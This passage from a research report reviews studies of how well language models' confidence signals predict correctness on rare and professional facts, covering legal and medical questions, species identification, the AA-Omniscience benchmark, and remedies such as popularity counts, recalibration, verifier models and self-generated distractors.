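Agreement did better on open questions. These had no database of right answers, so Dahl and colleagues sampled two answers to each question and had GPT-4 judge whether they contradicted each other. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so the contradiction rate is a lower bound on the share of questions that got a false answer. When asked for the central holding of a case (the legal principle it established), GPT-4 contradicted itself on 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases. Each figure comes from only 100 cases. As a judge of contradictions,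 GPT-4 agreed with two human coders about as often as they agreed with each other.

The exception was a question about what happened to a case afterwards. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4's answers conflicted only 8% of the time, because it usually replied that the matter ended there. But the Supreme Court sends many cases back to lower courts. Repeating the question would only have produced the same plausible default answer.

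A false premise in a question causes another kind of error. When Dahl and colleagues asked what a judge had argued in a dissent that the judge never wrote, GPT-4 accepted the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases. The higher rate for appeals courts is consistent with an effect of rarity, but GPT-4 usually accepted the false premise even for the most famous court.

### Rules that change

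Much professional knowledge goes out of date. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day, on topics including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one answer for the whole of the UK when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

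An outdated rule is in some ways the opposite of a rare fact. Suppose a government changes an income limit, and a model's training text contains 500 documents with the old figure and 20 with the new one. A model whose probabilities match that text gives the old figure 96% of the time, and ten samples at temperature 1 have a 68% chance of all containing it. The model is wrong about the law even though it is well calibrated to its training text. Its stated confidence would probably also be high, since the topic is familiar. Self-evaluation could help only if the model can identify the new figure as the replacement.

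Rules that apply in only one part of a country are closer to long-tail facts. A model's training data may contain a lot about the English version of a rule and very little about the Welsh one, so the model may give the English version when asked about Wales. This resembles how a common statement can overshadow a rare one that shares most of its words.

Full Fact scored the chatbots on criteria including consistency and whether they communicated uncertainty, but neither is a numerical confidence score. The findings show that the problem exists, but 22 questions are too few to establish how common it is.

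### Confidence in medicine

Studies of medical models mostly find that their confidence is unreliable. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) summarises work from 2025 and 2026 in which both stated confidence and token probabilities overestimated accuracy and carried little information about whether an answer was right. Calibration also differed between specialties. These differences might equally reflect how much text exists about each specialty or how hard its questions are, and the summary doesn't link them to either.

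Tang and Chen attribute unreliable confidence to the way models learn to answer. They argue that post-training raises accuracy but inflates confidence, and that a model that writes its diagnosis as text assigns probabilities to words rather than to diagnoses. To test the second idea, they trained two versions of the same medical model on the same images, which included X-rays and tissue slides. One version wrote its answers as text, and the other had an added component that gave a probability for each option on a list.

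Two versions of a model were trained on the same images, one to score answer options and the other to answer in text. Reliability error, which measures how far probabilities stray from observed accuracy, was 9 to 126 times lower for the option-scoring version in three of the four groups of tasks. The two versions classified images with similar accuracy, 69% for option scoring and 65% for text, and the text version did better at counting blood cells. Scarcity of medical data can't explain the difference, since both versions saw the same images. But the option-scoring version also received more training signal from each image, so the form of the answer may not be the whole cause. The test sets were small, with 200 examples in three groups and 126 in the fourth, and the tasks involved reading images, not recalling facts.

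Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, argue the opposite for medicine, finance and cybersecurity. They say that confidentiality and legal liability keep good training text scarce in these fields, and that the definitive tone of the text that does exist teaches models to sound surer than they should. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers did not measure either effect.

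Their experiments do show that training on a small specialist collection can make a model less accurate. When they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a limited set of examples, its average accuracy on three specialist tests and one general test fell from 40% to 19%. With the full set, it stayed at 40%. These results concern accuracy, so they only indirectly support a link between scarcity and overconfidence.

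### A medical model that was less accurate and more confident

If scarce text were the main problem, more medical training should help a model with medical language. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B, a general chat model, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. They built two tests from notes in patients' records, where experts had marked terms that someone with at most a seventh-grade education would find hard.

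The first test had 1,495 questions. Each gave a term in context and five definitions, with the four wrong ones chosen for their similarity to the right one. The second had 2,990 questions about whether a word was jargon in its context. For example, "tears" is an ordinary word in most texts but a technical one in a note about muscles.

| Model | Choosing the definition | Spotting jargon |
|---|---|---|
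| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 58.8% |
| UltraMedical | 74.1% | 53.1% |

The general model did better on both tests, though the two-point difference in choosing definitions is within the margin of error. Keng and Sun read each model's confidence from the scores it gave to the answer letters, so their measure isn't a black-box signal. UltraMedical was more overconfident on both tests, and the gap was largest among its most confident answers.

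The errors on the second test suggest why. UltraMedical missed 368 questions that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. Almost all of the general model's errors were the opposite, calling jargon ordinary. UltraMedical seems to have learned to label anything in a clinical note as jargon by default. Half the words in this test were jargon, so a model that always answered "jargon" would score 50%, not far below UltraMedical's 53.1%.

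Keng and Sun traced much of this default to a few internal components that both models have but UltraMedical relies on more heavily. When they fitted new weights for these components on 1,200 training questions, two of them lost nearly all their influence, and UltraMedical's accuracy at spotting jargon rose to 56.1%. The same procedure slightly lowered the general model's accuracy.

This fits the earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that fine-tuning examples set a model's fallback guess. But the result doesn't establish that medical training generally makes models overconfident, because Keng and Sun compared only one pair of small models. They note that UltraMedical's training data and training method could both have contributed, and they tried to train a controlled version but could not get a good enough model. Their test also selected words that lay people find hard, many of which are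 common in medical writing. The test is therefore better evidence about the effects of jargon and specialist training than about rare facts.

### Rare species

Species records have a long tail, with thousands for a few species and hardly any for most. Xie, Lesperance and Taylor (2026) studied photographs of threatened and near-threatened arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, in *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*. One model described each photograph, a search system retrieved relevant text, and GPT-4o used both to classify the animal. It worked down from class to species and stopped at the first level where it was unsure. The table shows GPT-4o's answers for 950 photographs.

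| Level | Photographs for which GPT-4o gave an answer | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 100% | 97% |
| Order | 97% | 87% |
| Family | 78% | 69% |
| Genus | 23% | 45% |
| Species | 6% | 45% |

GPT-4o declined to answer far more often at the levels where it was less accurate, which made its refusals a useful warning. The answers it did give were still not safe to rely on. It named a species for only 55 photographs, and more than half of those names were wrong.

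To give each answer a numerical score, Xie and colleagues fed GPT-4o's prompt and reply to an open model, then trained a small network on that model's internal activity to predict whether the answer was right. On 829 photographs, with all the levels pooled, the best version of the network had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, depending on the open model, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o's own token probabilities.

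But most of that improvement could come from knowing the level of the answer. On the figures in the table, a score that depended only on the level, treating all family names alike, would have an AUROC of about 0.78. When Xie and colleagues averaged the AUROC within each level, the networks built on one open model, Qwen3, scored 0.49 to 0.52, no better than guessing, while token probabilities scored 0.62. The networks had mostly learned that species are harder to name than classes, just as a signal can score well on PopQA by separating easy questions from hard ones.

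Nearly every page about a beetle implies that it is an insect, while few pages mention any particular threatened species. But the taxonomic levels differ in more than rarity. There are far more species than classes to choose from, and telling two species apart may require details that the photograph or its description lacks. GPT-4o also had retrieved text to work with, so its errors were not purely failures of memory. Xie and colleagues did not test stated confidence or sample agreement, which they considered too costly for this system. The experiment therefore shows how strongly pooled scores can mislead on long-tailed data, but not how the usual black-box signals behave on rare species.

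### Declining to answer across six fields

The broadest current test of professional facts is AA-Omniscience, from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues launched it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used several companies' models to check that the questions were difficult.

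Some of the questions are clearly about long-tail facts. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. Others ask for an exact figure that probably appears in many reference tables, such as the heat content of coal coke.

The models get no documents or search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues then compute

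hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Neither formula uses a confidence score. The benchmark measures whether a model declines when it should, a single yes-or-no decision, so it provides no calibration curve or AUROC.

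In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, meaning they gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. A model that declined every question would have come fourth. The table compares some 2025 models with two of the leaders on the revised questions of October 2026. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, scores and hallucination rates.

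| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right answers as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 93% |

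The 2025 results show that a low hallucination rate can make a model's answers seem more reliable than they are. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%, and Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the more reliable models. But when the two models did answer, they were right about equally often. Haiku knew much less, so its caution did screen out many errors. Even so, more than half of the answers given were wrong.

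The hallucination rate can also make a strong model look bad. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69% because it attempts most of the questions it can't answer, but there are relatively few of those. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable but also gives far fewer wrong answers, so it has the highest score, 54. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest accuracy is 68%, for Fable 5.1. At least some of the newest models can therefore decline reliably on hard professional questions when the prompt encourages them to. These results don't show whether they would also do so without such a prompt.

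Scores from the two years are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. These changes lowered most models' scores, so the gains since 2025 are probably larger than the table suggests. The company also includes the benchmark in its overall index of model intelligence, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. This gives developers some reason to train models to decline to answer, but more reason to train models that know more.

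The published results by field aren't enough to tell whether scarce training text matters. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, and GPT-5.1 led in business. This variation suggests that developers' choices of training text and methods matter. Artificial Analysis colours its chart separately for each field, from green for the best model to red for the worst, so the chart ranks models within a field but doesn't show whether law is harder than health. Raw scores would also be hard to compare across fields, because the benchmark's makers selected difficult questions in every field and did not count how often each fact appears in training text.

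### Separating scarcity from difficulty

Many legal facts are rare even though legal text is plentiful. Court opinions are in the public domain, and Dahl and colleagues note that developers have trained models on them, yet only a few documents may name the judge in a particular district court case. This scarcity probably explains much of the drop in accuracy from famous cases to obscure ones. It explains less of the overconfidence, because when GPT-4 was asked who wrote an opinion, the confidence estimated from its samples exceeded its accuracy most for the Supreme Court. Scarcity also can't explain why a model confidently repeats a rule that has since changed.

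Researchers could measure the effect of scarcity by matching professional facts with ordinary ones. For a model whose training text is public, they could count the passages that mention both a case and the judge who wrote the opinion, and do the same for films and their directors. They would then compare opinions and films with the same count and a similar number of plausible answers. Because of the hard-easy effect, the model's accuracy on the two groups would also need to match.

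Suppose the model is right about 25% of the opinions and 25% of the films, with five passages per fact in both sets. If its samples agree 45% of the time on both, the legal subject adds no overconfidence beyond what comes from scarcity and the type of answer. If they agree 60% of the time on opinions and 45% on films, something about law adds 15 points of overconfidence, perhaps the definitive tone that Ma and colleagues suspect. The same comparison would work for stated confidence and self-evaluation, and with drug doses or species names in place of court opinions.

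Testing the effect of reasoning load requires a different comparison, within one set of cases. Researchers could ask a model who wrote each opinion, which requires only recall, and whether two of the opinions agree, which also requires judgement. They could then repeat the second question with both opinions in the prompt. If the model still answers at about chance and its sampled answers still match each other, missing facts are not the cause, and more training text about those cases would probably not make its confidence more reliable. If its accuracy rises sharply, the model had failed largely because it could not recall the opinions, even though the question seemed to test legal reasoning.

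## Can information from outside the model repair the signals?

Someone who knew that a basketball player was obscure could discount a model's confident answer about his birthplace. The model's output rarely shows how obscure a subject is, so researchers have tried to get this information from Wikipedia, questions with known answers, the training text and other models. All of these can improve average results, but few of the experiments report results for the rarest facts separately.

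### Adding popularity to the score

Ni and colleagues, whose 2025 study found that overconfidence was greatest on obscure basketball players, also tried using popularity to correct it. They combined the model's average token probability for each answer with the same three popularity counts, this time based on the model's answer instead of the correct one, so the counts can be computed without knowing the correct answer. They trained a small neural network on half of the questions to predict whether an answer was right, and tested it on the other half.

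Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, token probability alone predicted correctness 78.4% of the time, and adding all three counts raised this to 83.7%. Most of the gain came from relation popularity, measured here as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer. Relation popularity predicted correctness 79.9% of the time by itself and 83.0% when combined with token probability. Adding only the subject's popularity to token probability gave 79.2%.

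The average hides a pattern that matters here. The table shows the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three models.

| Signal | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability alone | 86.3% | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| With counts from Wikipedia | 94.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% |
| With the model's own popularity estimates | 87.7% | 81.7% | 71.5% |

The Wikipedia counts added 7.7 points on films, 5.0 on songs and only 3.0 on basketball players, the most obscure subjects. The basketball figures also overstate how useful the method would be in practice. Llama 3 and Qwen2 got so few of these questions right that the network learned to call every answer wrong, so Ni and colleagues kept all the right answers and an equal number of wrong ones. Random guessing would score 50% on this balanced set.

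On that balanced set, the counts raised Llama 3's score from 65% to 72%. If the network is equally good at spotting right and wrong answers, then on the full set, where only 13% of Llama 3's answers were right, 23% of the answers the network accepted would be right without the counts and 28% with them. Most accepted answers would still be wrong, so they would not be reliable.

Relation popularity probably works so well because it is close to a fact check. Llama 3 named Coline Serreau as the director of *Itinéraire d'un enfant gâté*, which Claude Lelouch directed, with an average token probability of 0.95. Only one Wikipedia article mentioned both Serreau and the film, and the network rejected the answer. The same rule fails on true facts that few pages record. Llama 3 correctly named Rob Epstein as the director of *The Celluloid Closet*, with a probability of 0.99, but the search found no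 article with both names, and the network rejected this answer too. For a birthplace that appears only on a club's website, the Wikipedia count is zero for the right town and for most of the wrong ones.

The counts also take more work than they seem to, because they require matching names to database entries and searching an encyclopedia for pages that mention both entities. Anyone who has found those pages could read them instead of counting them.

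Asking the model how familiar it is with a fact avoids the need for a search. Ni and colleagues had each model rate from 1 to 10 how familiar it was with the subject, with its answer and with the relationship between the two, which takes three short extra calls. These ratings added 1.9 points on average, about a third of the gain from Wikipedia, and including examples of correct ratings in the prompt did not help. On basketball players the ratings added 1.6 points, about half the gain from Wikipedia. They are therefore a workable substitute when no search is possible, but a weak one, perhaps because they draw on the same sense of familiarity that inflates the model's confidence.

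All these experiments started from token probability. A user who sees only the model's text could use sample agreement instead, but Ni and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Recalibrating one group at a time

Ordinary recalibration applies one rule to all questions, so it can't remove grouping loss. Chen and colleagues therefore reused their facts about birth years, founders and composers and fitted a separate rule for each group of questions, in four steps.

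1. Collect questions with known answers, and record the model's confidence in each answer and whether it was right.
2. Represent each question by the activity in the model's top layer, and train a decision tree on these representations. The tree splits the questions into eight groups, chosen so that questions with similar over- or underconfidence end up together.
3. In each group, fit an isotonic regression, a staircase-shaped function that converts a confidence score into an estimated accuracy and never goes down as the score rises.
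4. For a new question, find its group and apply that group's staircase.

The groups come from the data, so nobody has to decide in advance whether popularity or nationality matters more. Using these groups gave a better Brier score than one staircase for all questions in every one of 17 combinations of model, signal and relation. The improvement was usually small, with a median of about 0.005 on the usual scale. The largest was 0.037, for Mistral's stated confidence about composers, where the Brier score fell from 0.171 to 0.133.

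Chen and colleagues also plotted Mistral's calibration for groups of more and less popular entities. The curves were closer to the ideal line after group-wise recalibration than after ordinary recalibration, which is direct evidence that the method helps on less popular subjects. Chen and colleagues did not report Brier scores for these groups, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Even with more data, the method can't move a right answer above a wrong one from the same group that started with a higher score, because the step function it uses never decreases. Suppose one group contains only obscure people, and 30% of the answers about them are right. The method can lower the confidence in those answers from 60% to about 30%, which is a useful warning, but it can't show which ones are right.

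The method also needs many labelled questions. Chen and colleagues used about 5,000 facts per relation from a large public database to fit it and choose its settings. Facts that appear on one or two pages are the hardest to label in such numbers. On four smaller sets of about 1,000 questions, the method helped slightly with science and trivia but did worse than ordinary recalibration on medical flashcards and on questions about popular misconceptions. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse results to the open-ended form of those questions. Eight groups may also be too many for so few examples.

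Finally, the tree uses the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models can't see. These users could instead form groups from page views or the type of question. Wang and Zhang describe another option, APRICOT, which trains a second model to predict confidence from the question and answer text alone. It groups similar questions and uses each group's accuracy as the training target. It still needs questions with known answers, and its groups can mix famous and obscure subjects.

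### Counting phrases in the training text

Wikipedia only approximates a model's training text. When developers publish that text, researchers can count phrases in it directly. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) did this for RedPajama-INCITE, two open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They built a suffix array, an index for quickly counting any exact phrase. For each question and answer, they looked up the counts of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens), the key phrases of the question, and the whole answer.

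The counts alone were weak signals. On open questions, the frequency of a question's phrases separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6. The frequency of the answer was harder to use because very common answers were often wrong, as a model's default guesses tend to be.

The researchers then trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with and without the counts. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model when only exact matches counted as right.

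| Questions | Classifier | Token probability alone | With phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Decision tree | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| TriviaQA | Neural network | 77.6% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | Decision tree | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| NQ-Open | Neural network | 54.6% | 58.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open, a set of open factual questions, overstates how much the counts help. A simple cutoff on token probability scored 64.2%, better than the tree without counts, and the reported figures are consistent with a test set of only about 33 questions per run. Part of the gain also came from outputs in which the model repeated the "Q:" label from the prompt instead of answering, which a user could notice without a trillion-token index. With a looser definition of a right answer, token probability alone was close to guessing on NQ-Open and adding the counts brought the trees to between 61% and 65%, so the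 counts do add some information.

None of these results are broken down by how rare the facts are, and exact phrases are a poor measure of whether a fact is present. In the NQ-Open questions, 44% of the five-token phrases appeared nowhere in the corpus, but a fact can be in the training text in different words. Every phrase in a question can also be common even though the text never states the answer. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues counted phrases in the question and the answer separately, while Ni and colleagues counted pages that mention both names. That may be one reason why Ni and colleagues gained more, though the models and questions also differed.

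The method can't be used on most commercial models, because their developers keep the training text secret. A public web crawl could substitute for that text, since developers draw on much of the same web. But the crawl is least reliable for a fact that appears on only one or two pages, because the user needs to know whether a particular developer's training text included those pages, and the crawl can't show that.

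### Asking a second model

A second model could expose an error that the first repeats in every sample, provided it doesn't make the same error. Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap between the repeated errors of Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 70B, which looked encouraging.

They used this to build a detector. A verifier model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples turns the verifier's internal activity into an error score. The final score mixes this with the score of a similar classifier on the first model:

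score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the verifier

where λ is between 0 and 1 and comes from validation questions. When the classifier's training and test questions came from the same set, adding the verifier raised AUROC on repeated errors by 0.015 to 0.082. When the training questions came from a different set, the gain was 0.050 to 0.100.

The best values of λ suggest that much of the gain comes from the verifier. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier for Qwen2.5 7B, the best λ was 1, so the smaller model's own activity added nothing. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.85. A large verifier may have learned more of the answers, in which case the benefit on rare facts would depend on how many of them it has learned.

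The detector can work from the verifier's hidden states alone, so someone who uses a commercial model could pass its answers to an open model and train a classifier on the open model's hidden states. On repeated errors in school science questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 as the verifier, against 0.825 for the classifier on the model that gave the answers. Tan and colleagues tested only trivia and school science, so their results don't cover long-tail facts.

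In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) consulted other models through text alone. In their cooperative method, other models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model reads the comments and decides whether to accept it. In their competitive method, other models each write a rival answer and a passage supporting it. The first model then answers again with that passage in the prompt, and the system declines to answer if the model changes its answer in most of these trials. Each rival answer requires at least two more model calls.

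The paper compares both methods with 11 others, using three models and four sets of questions. The collaborative methods had the highest accuracy on the questions they chose to answer in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. With the competitive method, ChatGPT was right on 95% of the general-knowledge exam questions it answered, against 84% for the best of the other methods. But the published scores imply that it answered only about a third of the questions, compared with more than 60% for the other method. On a set that required linking several facts, it was right on 88% of the questions it answered, but it answered only about 5% of the set.

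None of the four sets measures popularity. The closest evidence is a separate test on elections held in 2023, after the models' training text ended. The right response was always to decline, but Mistral 7B declined less often for elections in Africa and Asia than for those elsewhere. Feng and colleagues treat this difference as a question of fairness. It also suggests that models can be least cautious about the regions their training text covers least, though an election held after that text ended is an unknown fact rather than a rare one.

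### Whether models fail independently

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more overlap between models than the 9.6% figure suggests. They compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions from one leaderboard, and 349 models on about 12,000 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where chance would give 13%.

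The two findings are compatible because their percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues reported the questions on which Qwen repeated Llama's error as a share of all questions, including those that Llama answered correctly. If Llama had been right on 60% of the questions, the shared errors would be 9.6 out of the remaining 40, or 24%. Multiple-choice questions also increase the overlap, because two models that are both wrong have only a few wrong options to choose from.

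The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. On the first leaderboard, the fitted rate of coinciding errors is about 74% for two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. This makes checking one leading model against another less reliable. In a related test, Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade the others, which inflated the scores of less accurate models because the grader accepted wrong answers that it shared.

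Both studies used exam questions, so neither directly measures how often models share errors about rare facts. There are reasons to expect either more or less overlap. If only two pages mention a player and one of them gives the wrong town, every model trained on that page may repeat the mistake. If no page gives the town, the models have to guess, and two models trained on much the same text about Norwegian handball players may both guess "Oslo".

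Suppose two models each recall the birthplaces of 20% of obscure Norwegian players, independently of each other, and answer "Oslo" for the rest, and that 30% of all the players were born in Oslo. When one model answers "Oslo", it is right 35% of the time. When both do, they are right 40% of the time. If the two models recall the same players because they learned from the same pages, agreement leaves accuracy at 35%.

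Birthdays are different because they are hard to guess. If each model recalls 20% of them and otherwise picks a random date, one model's date is right 20% of the time, but two matching dates are right 96% of the time. A second model is therefore most useful for such answers, but repeated sampling from one model already exposes most guesses on them.

Consulting other models has a better chance of helping when the models have stored a fact but can't always recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models often have this problem with less popular Wikipedia facts. One model might recall what another doesn't, but none of these studies measured how much recall failures overlap. Wang and Zhang warn that discussion among models with shared biases may only amplify the majority opinion. They also describe work in which comparing a model's answer with a weaker model's still provided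 useful information.

### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Some remedies need no outside source and use only the model's own outputs. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) starts from the observation that a model that knows little about a person may accept almost any claim about them. It might give 60% confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Both claims can't be true, so the 120% total shows that the model's confidence is inflated.

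Their method, DINCO, has the model produce rival answers and state its confidence in each one separately. Separate questions matter, because a model that sees all the rivals together can make its numbers add up to 100% by arithmetic. The method then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

normalised confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, confidence in the answer + weighted confidence in the rivals)

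A small auxiliary model supplies the weights, which reduce the influence of rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the answer. The final score is the average of this number and sample agreement.

For the obscure athlete from the start of the report, five of ten samples named one town, and the model stated 90% confidence in it. If the model also gives 80%, 70% and 60% to three other towns, the total is 3.0 and the normalised confidence is 0.9/3.0 = 0.30. Averaging this with the agreement of 0.5 gives 0.40, which is far more sensible than 90%. If familiarity with a name inflates confidence in every claim about that person, the division should cancel much of the effect. It can't help when the model is confident in one wrong town and doubts the others.

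On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, Qwen3-8B had a higher total confidence over ten candidate answers when its own answer was wrong. DINCO reached an AUROC of 0.879, against 0.785 for agreement among ten samples, and agreement among 100 samples still scored lower than DINCO. This version of DINCO uses token probabilities, so the test of the text-only version on SimpleQA, whose questions are hard and often obscure, is more relevant to users of commercial models.

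| Model and signal on SimpleQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sample agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1, text-only DINCO | 0.161 | 0.605 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sample agreement | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text-only DINCO | 0.079 | 0.697 |

The text-only version was better calibrated than plain agreement for both models but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For GPT-4.1 the two effects nearly cancelled, with Brier scores of 0.251 and 0.252. DINCO is better for getting a realistic confidence number, but plain agreement is better for deciding which answers to look up. Wang and Stengel-Eskin did not sort the questions by popularity, so their results show how the method does on difficult questions but not how its performance changes as facts become rarer.

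Wang and Zhang published the broadest comparison of such methods in June 2026. It covers 24 text-only methods and four models, from Qwen3-4B to DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. No method was best everywhere, but methods that compare candidate answers and hybrids that combine several signals generally did well. BSDetector, one of the simplest hybrids, gives sample agreement a weight of 0.7 and the model's assessment of its own answer a weight of 0.3.

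The comparison did not include a set of questions about rare facts. Besides TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, it used HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. Its rankings are a sensible starting point for choosing a method, but the order could change on rare facts, where the model's list of candidates may not contain the right answer.

### Testing a remedy on the tail

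A gain in an average score, such as pooled AUROC on PopQA, can come entirely from telling famous subjects apart from obscure ones. Popularity counts and group-wise recalibration are especially likely to produce such gains, because that is the information they add. To be convincing, a remedy would have to beat, within a narrow band of the rarest facts, a baseline that uses only the question type and the subject's popularity.

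Such a test needs more questions than most of these studies used. If a model is right on 5% of the questions in the rarest band, 500 questions give only 25 right answers. By a standard approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.70 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.82, and most of the gains in this section would be too small to detect. With 2,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 0.64 to 0.76.

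Researchers usually fit a remedy on labeled questions from the same collection they test it on, but users rarely have known answers for rare facts. A fairer test would fit the popularity network, the group staircases or the verifier's classifier on well-documented facts and test them on facts that appear on fewer than five pages. If a correction learned from well-documented facts still works on rare ones, people can use it where they have no labels.

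To test whether a second model helps, researchers would count the repeated errors it shares with the first model at each level of rarity, and divide by the number of questions both models get wrong. They would also give the first model the same number of extra calls for comparison. If ten samples split between two models catch no more errors than ten samples from one, the second model isn't supplying independent evidence.
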